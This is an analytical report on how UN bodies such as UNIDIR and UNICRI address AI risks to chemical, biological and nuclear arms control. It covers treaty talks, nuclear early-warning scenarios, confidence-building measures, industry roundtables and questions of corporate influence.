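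Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie saw little reason to expect the next Review Conference, in 2027, to rescue the process. Many states would be reluctant to spend another four years on talks that might produce nothing. Some delegates had begun to ask whether a different forum would work better.

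UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), published on 25 November, urged members to adopt measures that cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled ones and attacks on agriculture and equipment. The Working Group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December, with five days to finish. António Guterres warned it by video that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers" and that AI could greatly increase the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). The advisory body was still a proposal when the session began.

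Meyer told treaty members in August that they might need to write some decisions so that the 2027 conference could put them into effect at once. Otherwise, those decisions might have to wait for the following conference in 2032.

### Chemical weapons

UNIDIR has published very little on AI and chemistry. Of the seven newest publications in its *Chemical and biological weapons* list, which runs to May 2026, five are on biological weapons or biosecurity and two are on a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. None is about AI and chemical weapons.

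UNIDIR's main chemical project for 2026 is the global initiative to strengthen industry verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNIDIR justified the initiative by pointing to the return of chemical weapons and the need to reinforce confidence in the treaty. It did not mention AI when describing its plans.

But the two subjects are connected, because states' declarations depend partly on lists of known chemicals, and AI can propose compounds that nobody has made before. The CWC's general ban would still apply to a new compound intended as a weapon, but verification built around lists might be slow to detect it. A review of industry verification would be a good place to assess how serious this problem is.

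UNIDIR has good reason not to do all of this work itself, because the OPCW already does much of it. In June 2025, the OPCW and China held a four-day workshop in Shanghai on AI and chemical safety. The OPCW (2025) reported that AI was making chemical synthesis and forensics more efficient and improving predictions of toxicity, and that participants had considered the risks as well as the benefits. In March 2026, it published a final report on AI of more than 100 pages by a temporary working group of its Scientific Advisory Board (OPCW, 2026). BWC members, by contrast, were still negotiating over the body that could set up such a group.

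Toxins are one subject that UNIDIR could usefully study. They are poisons that living things produce, and both the BWC and the CWC cover them. An AI model that designs proteins may therefore raise questions under both treaties, but the OPCW's scientists advise only on the CWC. UNIDIR already has a single expert network for biological and chemical weapons, so it could study the overlap without setting up anything new.

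## UNIDIR's work on AI and nuclear weapons

UNIDIR's nuclear research is mostly about governments, whereas its biological work also covers laboratories and terrorists. Most of the nuclear research appears in broader studies of military AI by UNIDIR's technology programme, where it is often brief. It takes up about three pages of a 2023 risk taxonomy and one box, shared with chemical and biological weapons, in a July 2025 study.

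### Where AI could enter nuclear decisions

Decisions about nuclear weapons rely on radars and satellites that watch for missile launches, and on analysts who compare their signals with other intelligence. Planners prepare options, leaders choose one, and communications systems carry the order. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), describes possible uses for AI in early warning, intelligence, weapon delivery systems, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

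Early warning may be the most attractive use of AI. UNIDIR's risk taxonomy, *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), describes how image-recognition software could spot unusual movements of troops or equipment, and how sensors could classify an adversary's behaviour without waiting for an analyst. Language models could summarise intelligence reports and help with planning. In April 2023, for example, a technology company demonstrated battle-management software that collected intelligence, answered questions in a chat window and suggested courses of action.

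Nuclear forces have been slow to adopt digital technology because any new system may bring new weaknesses. The United States and the Soviet Union were interested in automation for decades but kept people in charge of launch decisions. Puscas expects concern about new weaknesses to make states cautious about AI in command and control too, and thinks AI is more likely to affect delivery, for example through uncrewed vehicles. States that worry about the survival of their arsenals may accept more risk than others.

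AI outside nuclear systems could also increase nuclear risk. If better sensors and autonomous weapons let one state find and destroy another's missiles by conventional means, the second state may fear that it could not retaliate after an attack. It might then plan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Puscas adds that governments may overestimate a rival's AI, so even a capability that barely exists could have the same effect.

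### How a false alarm could spread

In one of Puscas's scenarios, the AI in an air defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors within eight seconds. Other states' warning systems detect the interceptors, and those states may order counter-attacks. Eight seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to intervene, but a slower chain of events with people at every step could also go wrong, for example during a tense dispute between two nuclear-armed states, A and B.

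1. **Early warning.** A's software classifies a glare as a missile launch and displays an alert.
2. **Intelligence analysis.** A language model drafts a briefing for A's leader. It combines the alert with fake online posts about B's troops, so the leader appears to have two pieces of evidence that support each other.
3. **Planning.** Another program ranks A's options on the assumption that an attack has begun. It puts moving A's mobile missiles out of their bases at the top.
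4. **Communications.** The leader has ten minutes to decide and accepts the recommendation. The order goes out.
5. **The other side's response.** B's satellites detect the missiles leaving their bases. This alarm is accurate, and B prepares its own forces. A's officers then take B's preparations as confirmation of the original alert.

The intelligence check is supposed to catch the warning software's mistakes. Suppose the software misreads 1 in 100 unusual signals and the check misses 1 in 100 false alarms. If their errors are independent, both fail for 1 unusual signal in 10,000. But if the check relies on the software's output and repeats half of its mistakes, both fail for 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often.

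People could still break the chain if, for example, an officer checked the raw data or a different kind of sensor, or A's leader called B's. Puscas points out that accidental wars have been relatively rare because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out. But people under stress may also trust AI more, and a polished display can hide doubtful data. SIPRI (2025) warned that recommendations from an opaque system can bias a leader towards acting.

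False alarms can also happen without AI, and better software might have recognised the glare and prevented this one. UNIDIR's scenarios show only how an accident might happen, so they can't settle the important question of whether AI would cause more false alarms than it prevented.

### The 2023 risk taxonomy

The taxonomy was the first phase of a project on confidence-building measures for AI, which UNIDIR launched with a framing paper in December 2022. Puscas drew on published research and interviews with seven experts, and used hypothetical incidents to show how one kind of risk could lead to another.

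Puscas divides the risks into two groups. Risks of the technology itself include safety failures, cyberattacks on AI systems and problems in how people work with them. Risks to global security include miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. In the example above, the misread glare is a safety failure and the misleading briefing leads to miscalculation. Moving the missiles is what Puscas calls inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising how threatening the action will look to the other side.

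Puscas is more alarmed about proliferation than many biosecurity experts are. In the taxonomy, Puscas warns that AI may reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill, and says that "small" barriers separate designing a toxic molecule on a computer from producing it, partly because many companies now offer chemical synthesis. As evidence, Puscas cites the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, but it stopped at computer designs and so does little to support the claim about production.

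Puscas aimed to give diplomats a common vocabulary for the project's second phase, and did not rank the risks or recommend measures. The vocabulary is useful, but a government with a limited budget would still not know which risk to deal with first.

### Confidence-building measures

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) completed the project. Confidence-building measures are agreed procedures that help states prevent hostilities, avoid escalation and trust each other more. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities. European agreements in 1986 and 1990 added verification and on-site inspections.

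Measures like these suit nuclear AI because some of them work without revealing secrets. A hotline could help A and B even if A did not admit that software had raised the alarm. Other measures would require more openness. To warn B before a military exercise that used AI, A would have to disclose that it had such a system.

Many governments like the idea of confidence-building measures, but for different reasons. In talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that the measures should complement binding rules, not replace them. Türkiye wanted to prioritise them as part of a step-by-step approach, and the United Kingdom argued that a treaty would not be an adequate substitute for them. Opponents of a treaty could therefore support the measures as an alternative, while states that want one might see them as a delaying tactic.

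Puscas found that governments had often called for such measures without discussing in any depth what they should contain. To prompt that discussion, Puscas drew up a list of possible measures, both narrow and broad, and sought states' reactions through a closed workshop and a survey on how acceptable and effective the measures would be. The list did not necessarily represent UNIDIR's position.

### The July 2025 study

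In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain, which invited states and other organisations to submit their views. The resolution does not refer to AI in the context of nuclear weapons, according to the news agency Inter Press Service. UNIDIR responded with *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study by six of its researchers that draws on years of UNIDIR research and its meetings with outside experts, including those at RAISE.

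Persi Paoli and colleagues submitted the analysis to the Secretary-General under the resolution, and UNIDIR also published it with small changes. For instance, the published summary adds that common principles on military AI could later become voluntary norms.

According to the box on weapons of mass destruction, most of the nuclear debate has been about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nuclear-armed states are under growing pressure to keep AI out of these systems or limit its use there, and several have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. A small but growing body of research covers other subjects, such as the use of AI for monitoring and verification, and its effects on the nuclear supply chain. For chemical and biological weapons, the debate is mainly about early research, such as the discovery of new agents. Persi Paoli and colleagues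 add that AI could also help produce these weapons or spread disinformation about them.

Their discussion of escalation covers military AI in general. If two adversaries use systems that react to each other in microseconds, a crisis could escalate before any commander can stop it, which is sometimes called a "flash war". They thought AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would make this more plausible. In 2025 they described such agents as "on the horizon", but these are now common in civilian software work. They also warned that slower systems could cause escalation by recommending aggressive action, which is closer to the example of A and B.

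In these UNIDIR papers, "proliferation" mostly means the spread of AI itself. They discuss how armed groups could adapt commercial or open-source tools and how military systems could end up on the illegal market. They do not examine how much AI would help a state or a terrorist group acquire a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

### Studying systems that governments keep secret

The main objection to this research is that nuclear-armed states disclose too little for outsiders to study NC3. Puscas acknowledged in 2023 that how much states already use AI in NC3 is not public. Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that complexity and secrecy make detailed discussion speculative "to a degree". An outsider can warn that AI might misread a radar signal, but may not know whether a state uses AI for that task or whether another safeguard would catch the error.

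UNIDIR works around the problem by relying on public information. Its researchers use published studies, interviews, official statements and hypothetical incidents. They also apply what is known about AI in other settings, since civilian software that fails in unfamiliar conditions may well fail the same way in a military headquarters.

This approach works best for conclusions that don't depend on secret details. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that military AI often lacks good training data and may respond unpredictably to situations missing from that data. Missile-warning systems are an extreme case because no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers of any such system have to rely on tests and simulations. The approach is much weaker for estimating how likely an accident is, because that depends on safeguards that states keep secret.

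Secrecy also makes official promises hard to assess. A government could truthfully say it had no plans to use AI in nuclear decision-making while using AI to sort the warning data its leaders base those decisions on. Even if a promise covered such uses, outsiders could not check it without some access to the systems.

UNIDIR would not need secret information to learn more about how people respond to AI advice. It could give military officers invented radar data, give some of them AI advice that is occasionally wrong, and compare how often each group misreads a harmless signal. The results would show how readily trained people accept a machine's mistake, though not how any real nuclear force behaves.

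### The ten-step road map

Persi Paoli and colleagues end with ten recommendations. None of them mentions nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the last column of the table gives an assessment of how relevant each one is to those weapons.

| Step | Who acts | Recommendation | Does it bear on these weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN member states | Set up a UN process on military AI | Yes: it could agree on warnings before exercises and reports of near misses |
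| 2 | Regional bodies | Discuss military AI in existing regional forums | Partly: measures could suit a region with particular nuclear tensions |
| 3 | Regional bodies | Start dialogues between regions | Little |
| 4 | Governments | Write a national strategy on AI in security and defence | Yes: it should specify which uses to pursue or avoid |
| 5 | Governments | Create oversight bodies and review processes | Yes: they should consider dual-use concerns before deployment |
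| 6 | Governments and defence organisations | Be open about military AI and accountable for it | Yes, though secrecy limits what states will publish |
| 7 | Defence organisations and regulators | Improve the quality and management of data | Partly: better data could reduce errors, but data on real attacks will stay scarce |
| 8 | Defence organisations and contractors | Manage systems from design to disposal | Yes: this includes human override and keeping old systems from armed groups |
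| 9 | Defence organisations, companies and educators | Train military personnel | Yes: officers could learn when to doubt a system |
| 10 | Defence organisations and military leaders | Update doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement | Partly: this would clarify who is responsible |

The most useful idea for nuclear weapons is probably a system in which states report incidents and near misses involving AI. If a state told other governments that its software had mistaken glare for a missile, they could check their own systems for the same fault. Such a system is also one of the hardest to achieve, because the reporting state would be admitting a weakness in its defences to the states it fears most. States might find it easier to begin with accidents in logistics or maintenance and include more sensitive systems later.

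The road map does not call on states to keep AI out of NC3 or to reserve launch decisions for people. Persi Paoli and colleagues say that they did not intend to examine any one type of system in depth, and they leave room for binding rules on particular uses. Even so, AI in NC3 is an obvious candidate for a use that a national strategy should avoid, and they could have named it without knowing any state's secrets.

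### A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction

UNIDIR has also studied how AI might affect a proposed zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Middle East. Members of the NPT called for such a zone in 1995. The working definition of the zone covers Iran, Israel and the 22 members of the Arab League, but Israel attended none of the first five sessions of the UN conference on the zone.

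In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security*, a paper for UNIDIR, bin Nasser (2025) expects AI to fuel an arms race in the region, or at least a race for civilian technology that could later have military uses. He compares the civilian race to a state learning to make its own nuclear fuel, which could bring it closer to a bomb even without a weapons programme. Neighbours may find AI even harder to judge, because civilian and military spending on it are difficult to tell apart. For example, Saudi Arabia announced a $40 billion fund for AI, and an outsider could not tell from that figure how much of the resulting technology might later help its armed forces.

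He overstates one argument, that the race is unique because AI lacks the export controls that apply to other dual-use technology. The United States was already restricting exports of advanced AI chips when the paper came out.

Bin Nasser finds that AI could make states either more or less likely to seek weapons of mass destruction. A state that falls behind in military AI might want a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon to restore the balance, and AI might make such a weapon cheaper or easier to develop. But AI might also make missiles and drones so accurate that weapons of mass destruction seem less useful. He does not say which effect would be stronger. Few governments in the region have publicly explained their views on military AI, so he had to rely partly on what he calls "deduction, inference, and generalization".

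If the zone were established, AI could map illegal trade networks and help inspectors check satellite images and declarations. Most of these tools are at an early stage, and a program might flag a state for cheating without giving reasons that a diplomat could understand. In a region with so little trust, such an accusation could do more harm than good.

bin Nasser recommends that states write national AI strategies and train their own experts. They would then be ready if regional talks on AI began, much as technical experts prepared for the nuclear test-ban treaty before governments were ready to agree on it. He advises against adding AI to the negotiations on the zone, which is already the only proposed zone to cover all weapons of mass destruction. This seems sensible, since another disputed subject would give reluctant governments another reason to delay. He also thinks that politics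 will affect the zone's prospects more than technology will.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Before the 2026 NPT review conference, UNIDIR and UNODA ran a series of events for participants. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) describes the third, a 90-minute online briefing held on 10 February as part of the Science and Technology Watchtower. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Alice Saltini of the Rhode Island School of Design and Shota Kamishima of the International Atomic Energy Agency discussed what AI could mean for the treaty's three main subjects: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

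Including the agency was a good choice because its inspectors might use AI to check nuclear material, whereas most of UNIDIR's other nuclear work concerns crises between nuclear-armed states.

The conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document, so delegates had no agreed text in which to use anything they had learned about AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet, withheld the final text because members could not resolve disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the US–Israeli war on Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

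## UNIDIR's meetings with technology companies

UNIDIR named no speakers from AI companies for its briefings on the biological and nuclear treaties. It meets companies mainly through the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which it runs with Microsoft, and through two large conferences that grew out of the roundtable. These meetings are mostly about military AI, such as software that analyses intelligence or helps commanders choose targets. Chemical and biological weapons hardly come up, and nuclear weapons come up mainly as a historical comparison.

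### The launch of RAISE

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched RAISE in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. According to UNIDIR, which does not name them, most participants came from industry and research, and a few represented governments. The participants reviewed how armed forces and security agencies were using AI, then chose subjects for later work.

The policy brief that followed, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), explains that the first meeting dealt only with military AI because governments were already giving it so much attention. The Netherlands had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea was about to host the second. UNIDIR intended RAISE to cover wider security questions later.

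The second RAISE meeting took place in Seoul from 4 to 6 September 2024, a few days before the summit there. UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* lists its aims as examining current approaches to AI in defence, applying the subjects chosen in Bellagio to practical situations, and agreeing on a work plan. UNIDIR and Microsoft also presented the Bellagio subjects at a joint session of the summit. UNIDIR gives no participant list for Seoul either.

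UNIDIR's *RAISE*, however, publicly lists 26 members. Six work for companies: two at Microsoft and one each at Advai, Cassi AI, Fujitsu and Hitachi America. Advai, a London company, tests AI for defence customers. The other members include officials from Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, and researchers from China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Few other groups bring such people together to discuss military technology.

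The list is incomplete because some members chose not to appear on it, so outsiders can't tell how many companies belong or whether any of them builds a leading general-purpose model. Nobody on the public list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and none of the job titles mentions biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons.

### The six priority themes

The Bellagio participants settled on six themes, and Afina and Persi Paoli attached 30 recommendations to them.

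| Theme | Main concern | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | States use the same terms in different ways | UNIDIR should keep an up-to-date lexicon and list of risks |
| Trust | States must trust each other, the technology and the people using it | Turn legal requirements into technical ones |
| The human element | Nobody agrees on what people should do at each stage | Budget for training and oversight |
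| Data practices | A system may learn from biased or unsuitable data | Set standards for data that others can check |
| Life cycle | Responsibility is unclear between design and disposal | Write guidelines for buying AI |
| Destabilization | AI may fuel arms races or reach armed groups | Agree on norms for states and companies, possibly in a treaty |

Almost any question about military AI fits under one of these headings. Their breadth helped UNIDIR organise its later conferences but gave governments little idea of what to do first. Afina and Persi Paoli don't mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by name. They warn in general terms that military AI could spread to malicious groups, and say that any safeguards should still allow fair access to the technology. Boulanin and colleagues later described the same conflict between safeguards and access in the open release of AI models,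 and they didn't resolve it either.

Afina and Persi Paoli recommend that governments identify "red lines", or uses of AI that should be off limits, based on evidence rather than exaggerated fears. This would be hard to apply to weapons of mass destruction. Evidence is a reasonable standard for a surveillance system that already has a record of errors, but for AI in nuclear early warning, the most convincing evidence of danger would be an accident. Governments would have to draw that line using tests, simulations and judgement.

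### The 2025 conference

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, and counted nearly 500 participants and more than 50 expert speakers. The programme mainly covered the six themes. The date was useful because governments and others had to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI under resolution 79/239 a few weeks later.

Several company speakers spoke openly about their industry's weaknesses. UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025) quotes David Sully, head of Advai: "We see these systems fail all the time". Sully thought that developers had plenty of principles but no plan for putting them into practice, and that nobody had yet worked out what counts as a robust system. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, which works in defence, acknowledged that the company also had to make a profit. Michael Karimian of Microsoft described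 the company's limits on real-time facial recognition for police and argued that firms had a duty to share what they learned.

Sully also raised the problem of verification, which is familiar from arms control. He had worked for the organisation in Vienna that monitors nuclear tests, which leave physical traces. An AI-guided weapon leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors might not be able to tell whether a state had broken a rule against it. A ban on AI in nuclear command would have the same problem.

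Ben Fawcett, also of Advai, gave the talk most clearly relevant to nuclear risk. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) describes the three kinds of test he covered. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as its maker claims, robustness tests check how well it works in conditions unlike its training data, and security tests check whether an enemy can deliberately fool it. A missile-warning program might pass the first by recognising launches in clear weather, but fail the second because of unfamiliar glare and the third because of a decoy. A buyer who saw only the reliability results would trust the program too much.

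Afina and Mannsperger add that an attacker could plant a false alarm in a military warning system, and that the resulting intelligence assessment might spread through allied networks before anyone noticed. They were discussing military systems in general, but their example closely resembles the chain of errors in Puscas's nuclear scenarios.

Google's Paree Zarolia explained how the company red-teams its language models, using both people and other AI models to find failures. Afina and Mannsperger write that the talk then moved on to labels for AI-generated content. They don't mention tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, even though Google DeepMind has published a safety framework. This was a missed opportunity, because diplomats could have asked a developer what such tests had found.

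### What UNIDIR concluded

UNIDIR published three reports by Afina and Mannsperger on the 2025 conference before the second conference in June 2026. The reports cover governance, technology and practical uses. Their main conclusion is that governments and companies already have many principles for military AI but rarely specify what these require in a particular system.

Part of the difficulty is language, because two governments could sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. Afina and Mannsperger point out in *Benchmark I* that "responsible AI" puts more weight on reliability and less on privacy in defence than in civilian industry. Chinese uses a single term for both "AI safety" and "AI security", which repeatedly caused confusion in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts.

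Another difficulty is that many people know how to build AI systems, but far fewer can work out when those systems will fail. A defence ministry without people who can do this has to rely on the developer's claims, and Afina and Mannsperger conclude that it has "no meaningful governance" of the system's reliability. They recommend that armed forces and regulators develop their own capacity for independent testing. Boulanin and colleagues made a similar recommendation for civilian AI.

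The third report, *Benchmark III* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), includes an argument by Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo that a rule on human control should specify why a person must be involved, what kind of involvement it requires and at what stage. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By this standard, their agreement has a gap, because it does not cover earlier stages, such as assessing the warning data.

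According to another speaker, Guangyu Qiao-Franco, that agreement came partly from years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese researchers. This is encouraging for bodies such as UNIDIR that bring people together, but it is hard to prove, because the two leaders might have reached the same agreement without the talks.

The reports also contradict each other on whether states could control AI as they control nuclear material. In *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger write that developers build the most capable models on "widely available hardware", which would leave export controls little to restrict. In *Benchmark I*, they describe chips as the most promising point of control, because a few manufacturers make them, they have serial numbers and some governments already restrict their export. *Benchmark I* is more convincing about the largest models, which need huge numbers of advanced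 chips. The argument in *Benchmark III* applies better to small biodesign tools, which a university group may be able to run on ordinary equipment.

The reports are limited as evidence because Afina and Mannsperger mostly summarise what speakers argued and don't test whether the speakers were right. They also describe the technology as it stood in March 2025, so their account was 15 months out of date by the next conference. For instance, they treat AI agents mainly as a question for 2026.

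### The 2026 conference

The second conference took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026, immediately after three days of informal exchanges on military AI under a new General Assembly resolution. More companies took part, including some of the best-known suppliers of military software. The table lists speakers named in accounts of the 2025 conference and in the 2026 agenda, UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026*, but leaves out a few smaller firms.

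| Company | Subject in 2025 | Subject in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advai | Testing AI for defence | How defence buyers evaluate AI |
| Cisco | – | AI and other disarmament fields |
| Comand AI | Responsibility and commercial pressure | – |
| Dynamo AI | – | Making AI rules enforceable |
| Google | Safety of language models | – |
| Helsing | – | From international norms to industry practice |
| Hitachi America | Data in war and peacetime | AI and other disarmament fields |
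| IBM Consulting | – | Participants' requirements for AI in defence |
| Kongsberg | – | From international norms to industry practice |
| Microsoft | Safeguards and shared standards | From international norms to industry practice |
| Palantir | – | Demonstration on AI governance |
| Udu Technologies | – | From international norms to industry practice |
| Volvo Cars | Manipulation of information | – |

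Defence suppliers made up much of the 2026 group, as suits a conference on military AI. Google is on the earlier list but not the 2026 one, and neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so the companies that know most about whether a chatbot could help someone with a biological weapon were largely missing.

The company sessions were mainly about buying, testing and governing AI. IBM Consulting ran an exercise throughout the conference to collect participants' ideas about what AI in defence should be required to do. Another panel discussed the role of investors, who can influence a company even where no law applies. UNIDIR posted a video of the whole event. The three stocktaking reports came out before these talks, so they don't cover them.

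UNIDIR says the 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not explain how it arrived at the number. The figure can't be compared with the nearly 500 participants in 2025, since reaching someone online may mean only that a post appeared on their screen.

In June 2026, UNIDIR introduced a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which it calls a "global, permanent platform" (UNIDIR, 2026). The conference is now part of the centre. The centre will also have a forum that outside participants can apply to join, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*.

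### The industry framework

UNIDIR's most direct attempt to influence companies is the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR and the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) launched it at the third REAIM summit (A Coruña, Spain, 4–5 February 2026). Beforehand, they held a closed meeting with companies about risks, possible misuse and gaps in testing. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, and UNIDIR (2026) names only the project's collaborators: Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation.

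UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a project page, last changed in August, that describes what the guidelines are for but doesn't set them out. In effect, UNIDIR and OHCHR have launched a project to write the framework. The guidelines are meant to give companies a common standard of conduct and show governments what to expect when they buy military AI. UNIDIR says a company's decisions about design, data, testing and support after a sale can affect the risk of harm. The framework will draw on international law and on the UN's principles for business and human rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011.

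The guidelines will be voluntary. UNIDIR names no company that has endorsed or tried them, and says that helping to write them implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. Some contributors have asked to remain anonymous. This makes it easier for a cautious company to join the discussion, but outsiders can't check later whether it follows the advice it helped to write.

Afina and Mannsperger warn that rules based only on voluntary disclosure and reports from industry may be inadequate for judging AI in security. They were writing about Latin America, where confidentiality clauses in contracts make independent research difficult, but the warning applies equally to a voluntary framework for the whole industry.

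Governments could make the guidelines stronger by writing them into contracts. If a guideline asked suppliers to list the conditions in which they had not tested a system, a defence ministry could refuse to buy a warning system without that list. The list would help nuclear forces, because officers would know when to distrust the software. Contracts would work less well for chatbots, because members of the public don't negotiate contracts with AI companies, and for biodesign tools, because many universities give them away.

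The framework covers only military AI, so it would not affect the release of a civilian model. Neither would the company codes that the Advisory Board proposed. UNODA and SIPRI's teaching materials do cover such releases, but they are mainly for students and researchers.

### How often these weapons come up

The published record of these meetings contains few references to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

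| Source | What it contains on these weapons |
|---|---|
| RAISE policy brief, 2024 | General warnings about proliferation; none of the weapons by name |
| *Benchmark I*, governance | A mention of AI in nuclear command and of language models that might help weapons spread; comparisons with arms control |
| *Benchmark II*, technology | Nothing |
| *Benchmark III*, practical uses | The agreement between Biden and Xi; lessons from nuclear arms control |
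| Agenda of the 2026 conference | A conversation with the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency; a panel on AI and other disarmament fields |
| Project page for the industry framework | Nothing |

Of the three reports, *Benchmark I* comes closest to addressing the main worry about civilian AI, because it mentions language models. The mention is in a summary of work by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up. Afina and Mannsperger refer there to "perceived concerns" about these models but don't discuss whether the concerns are justified.

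None of the 38 sessions in the 2026 agenda has chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in its title. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had 40 minutes, and the panel on other disarmament fields had just under an hour. Even if both had dealt only with these weapons, they would have filled only about a tenth of the programme. Other speakers may have mentioned the weapons in passing, but the organisers didn't make them a priority.

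There are good reasons for this, since the General Assembly had asked for views on military AI and UNIDIR has other projects on biological and nuclear weapons. The drawback is that those projects mostly reach diplomats and outside experts, and the companies and weapons specialists attend different UNIDIR meetings.

### Does Microsoft influence the agenda?

Microsoft is UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, has two employees on the public list of members, contributes to the industry framework and helps to fund the UNIDIR programme responsible for all three. UNIDIR (2026) also lists it as a co-sponsor of the 2026 conference. Karimian was one of five people who helped to review proposals for talks at the 2025 conference. One reasonable concern is that Microsoft could use these roles to steer the discussion away from rules that might cost it money.

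The same worry applies on a smaller scale to Advai, which sponsored the 2025 conference. Its staff argued there that armed forces should test AI more thoroughly. They may well be right, but more testing would also bring more business to firms like Advai.

The documents contain little evidence that Microsoft has kept out unwelcome ideas. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend ways to monitor and enforce compliance, want irresponsible behaviour to have direct consequences and do not rule out a treaty. Afina and Mannsperger question what companies report about themselves. The other four reviewers in 2025 came from the Red Cross, Kenya's defence ministry, a British data institute and an Israeli university, so Microsoft could not have chosen the talks alone.

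Influence over the choice of subject would be harder to detect. In military AI, states buy the systems and carry much of the legal responsibility for using them. Participants in a roundtable on civilian AI and biological weapons would have to discuss what Microsoft and its competitors should do about their own products, including whether the law should require the companies to test them for dangerous knowledge. The military focus was convenient for Microsoft, but that doesn't mean Microsoft asked for it. The coming summit is enough to explain the choice in 2024. That explanation has weakened since, because UNIDIR said at the start that it would widen RAISE's scope.

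UNIDIR responds to such criticism that governance will fail without industry. Companies do much of the research and provide much of the money, so they know things about the technology that diplomats don't, and they will have to carry out many of the rules. Gosia Loy, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, told the 2025 conference that it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset, UN News reported. Sully's remarks support this, because diplomats who write that a system must be robust need an engineer to explain that nobody has agreed on how to measure robustness.

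This is a good argument for listening to companies, but UNIDIR can listen to them without letting them sponsor the meeting or help select the speakers. The argument also applies most strongly to the companies UNIDIR has had least success in attracting. For biological and chemical risk, those are the developers of the leading general-purpose models and of biodesign tools, and a defence contractor can't speak for them.

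UNIDIR could easily reduce the concern by publishing how many of the unlisted RAISE members work for companies, without naming anyone, and by keeping sponsors' employees off the panel that reviews proposals. It could also put model developers and biosecurity experts in the same session at a future conference. The most useful question for them to discuss would be what test result would make a company delay a release.

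## UNICRI's studies of terrorist use of AI and its CBRN programme

UNIDIR's conferences are mainly about military uses of AI, while UNICRI studies how criminals and terrorists might use it, often with tools that anyone can buy or download. UNICRI also trains police, prosecutors and other officials to deal with CBRN materials. A terrorist's use of AI to acquire a CBRN weapon would be relevant to both areas of work, but UNICRI has published little that combines them.

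### From cybercrime to terrorism

UNICRI came to the subject through cybercrime. In March 2020, it held a workshop with Europol, the EU's police agency, and Trend Micro, a security software company. In November, the three published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Ciancaglini and colleagues, which covers AI as both a tool and a target of crime. People on underground forums were discussing bots that trade cryptocurrency, fake accounts that behave like ordinary social media users, and software that uses face recognition to find one person's profiles on several platforms. These discussions show that people were interested in the tools, but not that the tools worked. Legitimate traders had been trying to build similar trading bots for some time without much success.

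This work was the starting point for *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by UNICRI and the UN's counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT). Saudi Arabia funded the report. UNICRI and UNCCT had found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were using AI directly, so they looked for clues in the behaviour of cybercriminals, who tend to adopt technology early. This approach makes sense for fraud and hacking, where terrorists and criminals both want money or access to computers. It is less useful for biological weapons, because ordinary criminals have little use for a pathogen and so offer few clues about how a terrorist might get one.

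UNICRI and UNCCT relied mostly on published articles and official reports. They then held an online meeting on 9 February 2021, where experts reviewed the draft and answered a poll. Of the 27 participants, 12 (44 per cent) thought terrorist use of AI was "very likely" and the other 15 (56 per cent) thought it "somewhat likely".
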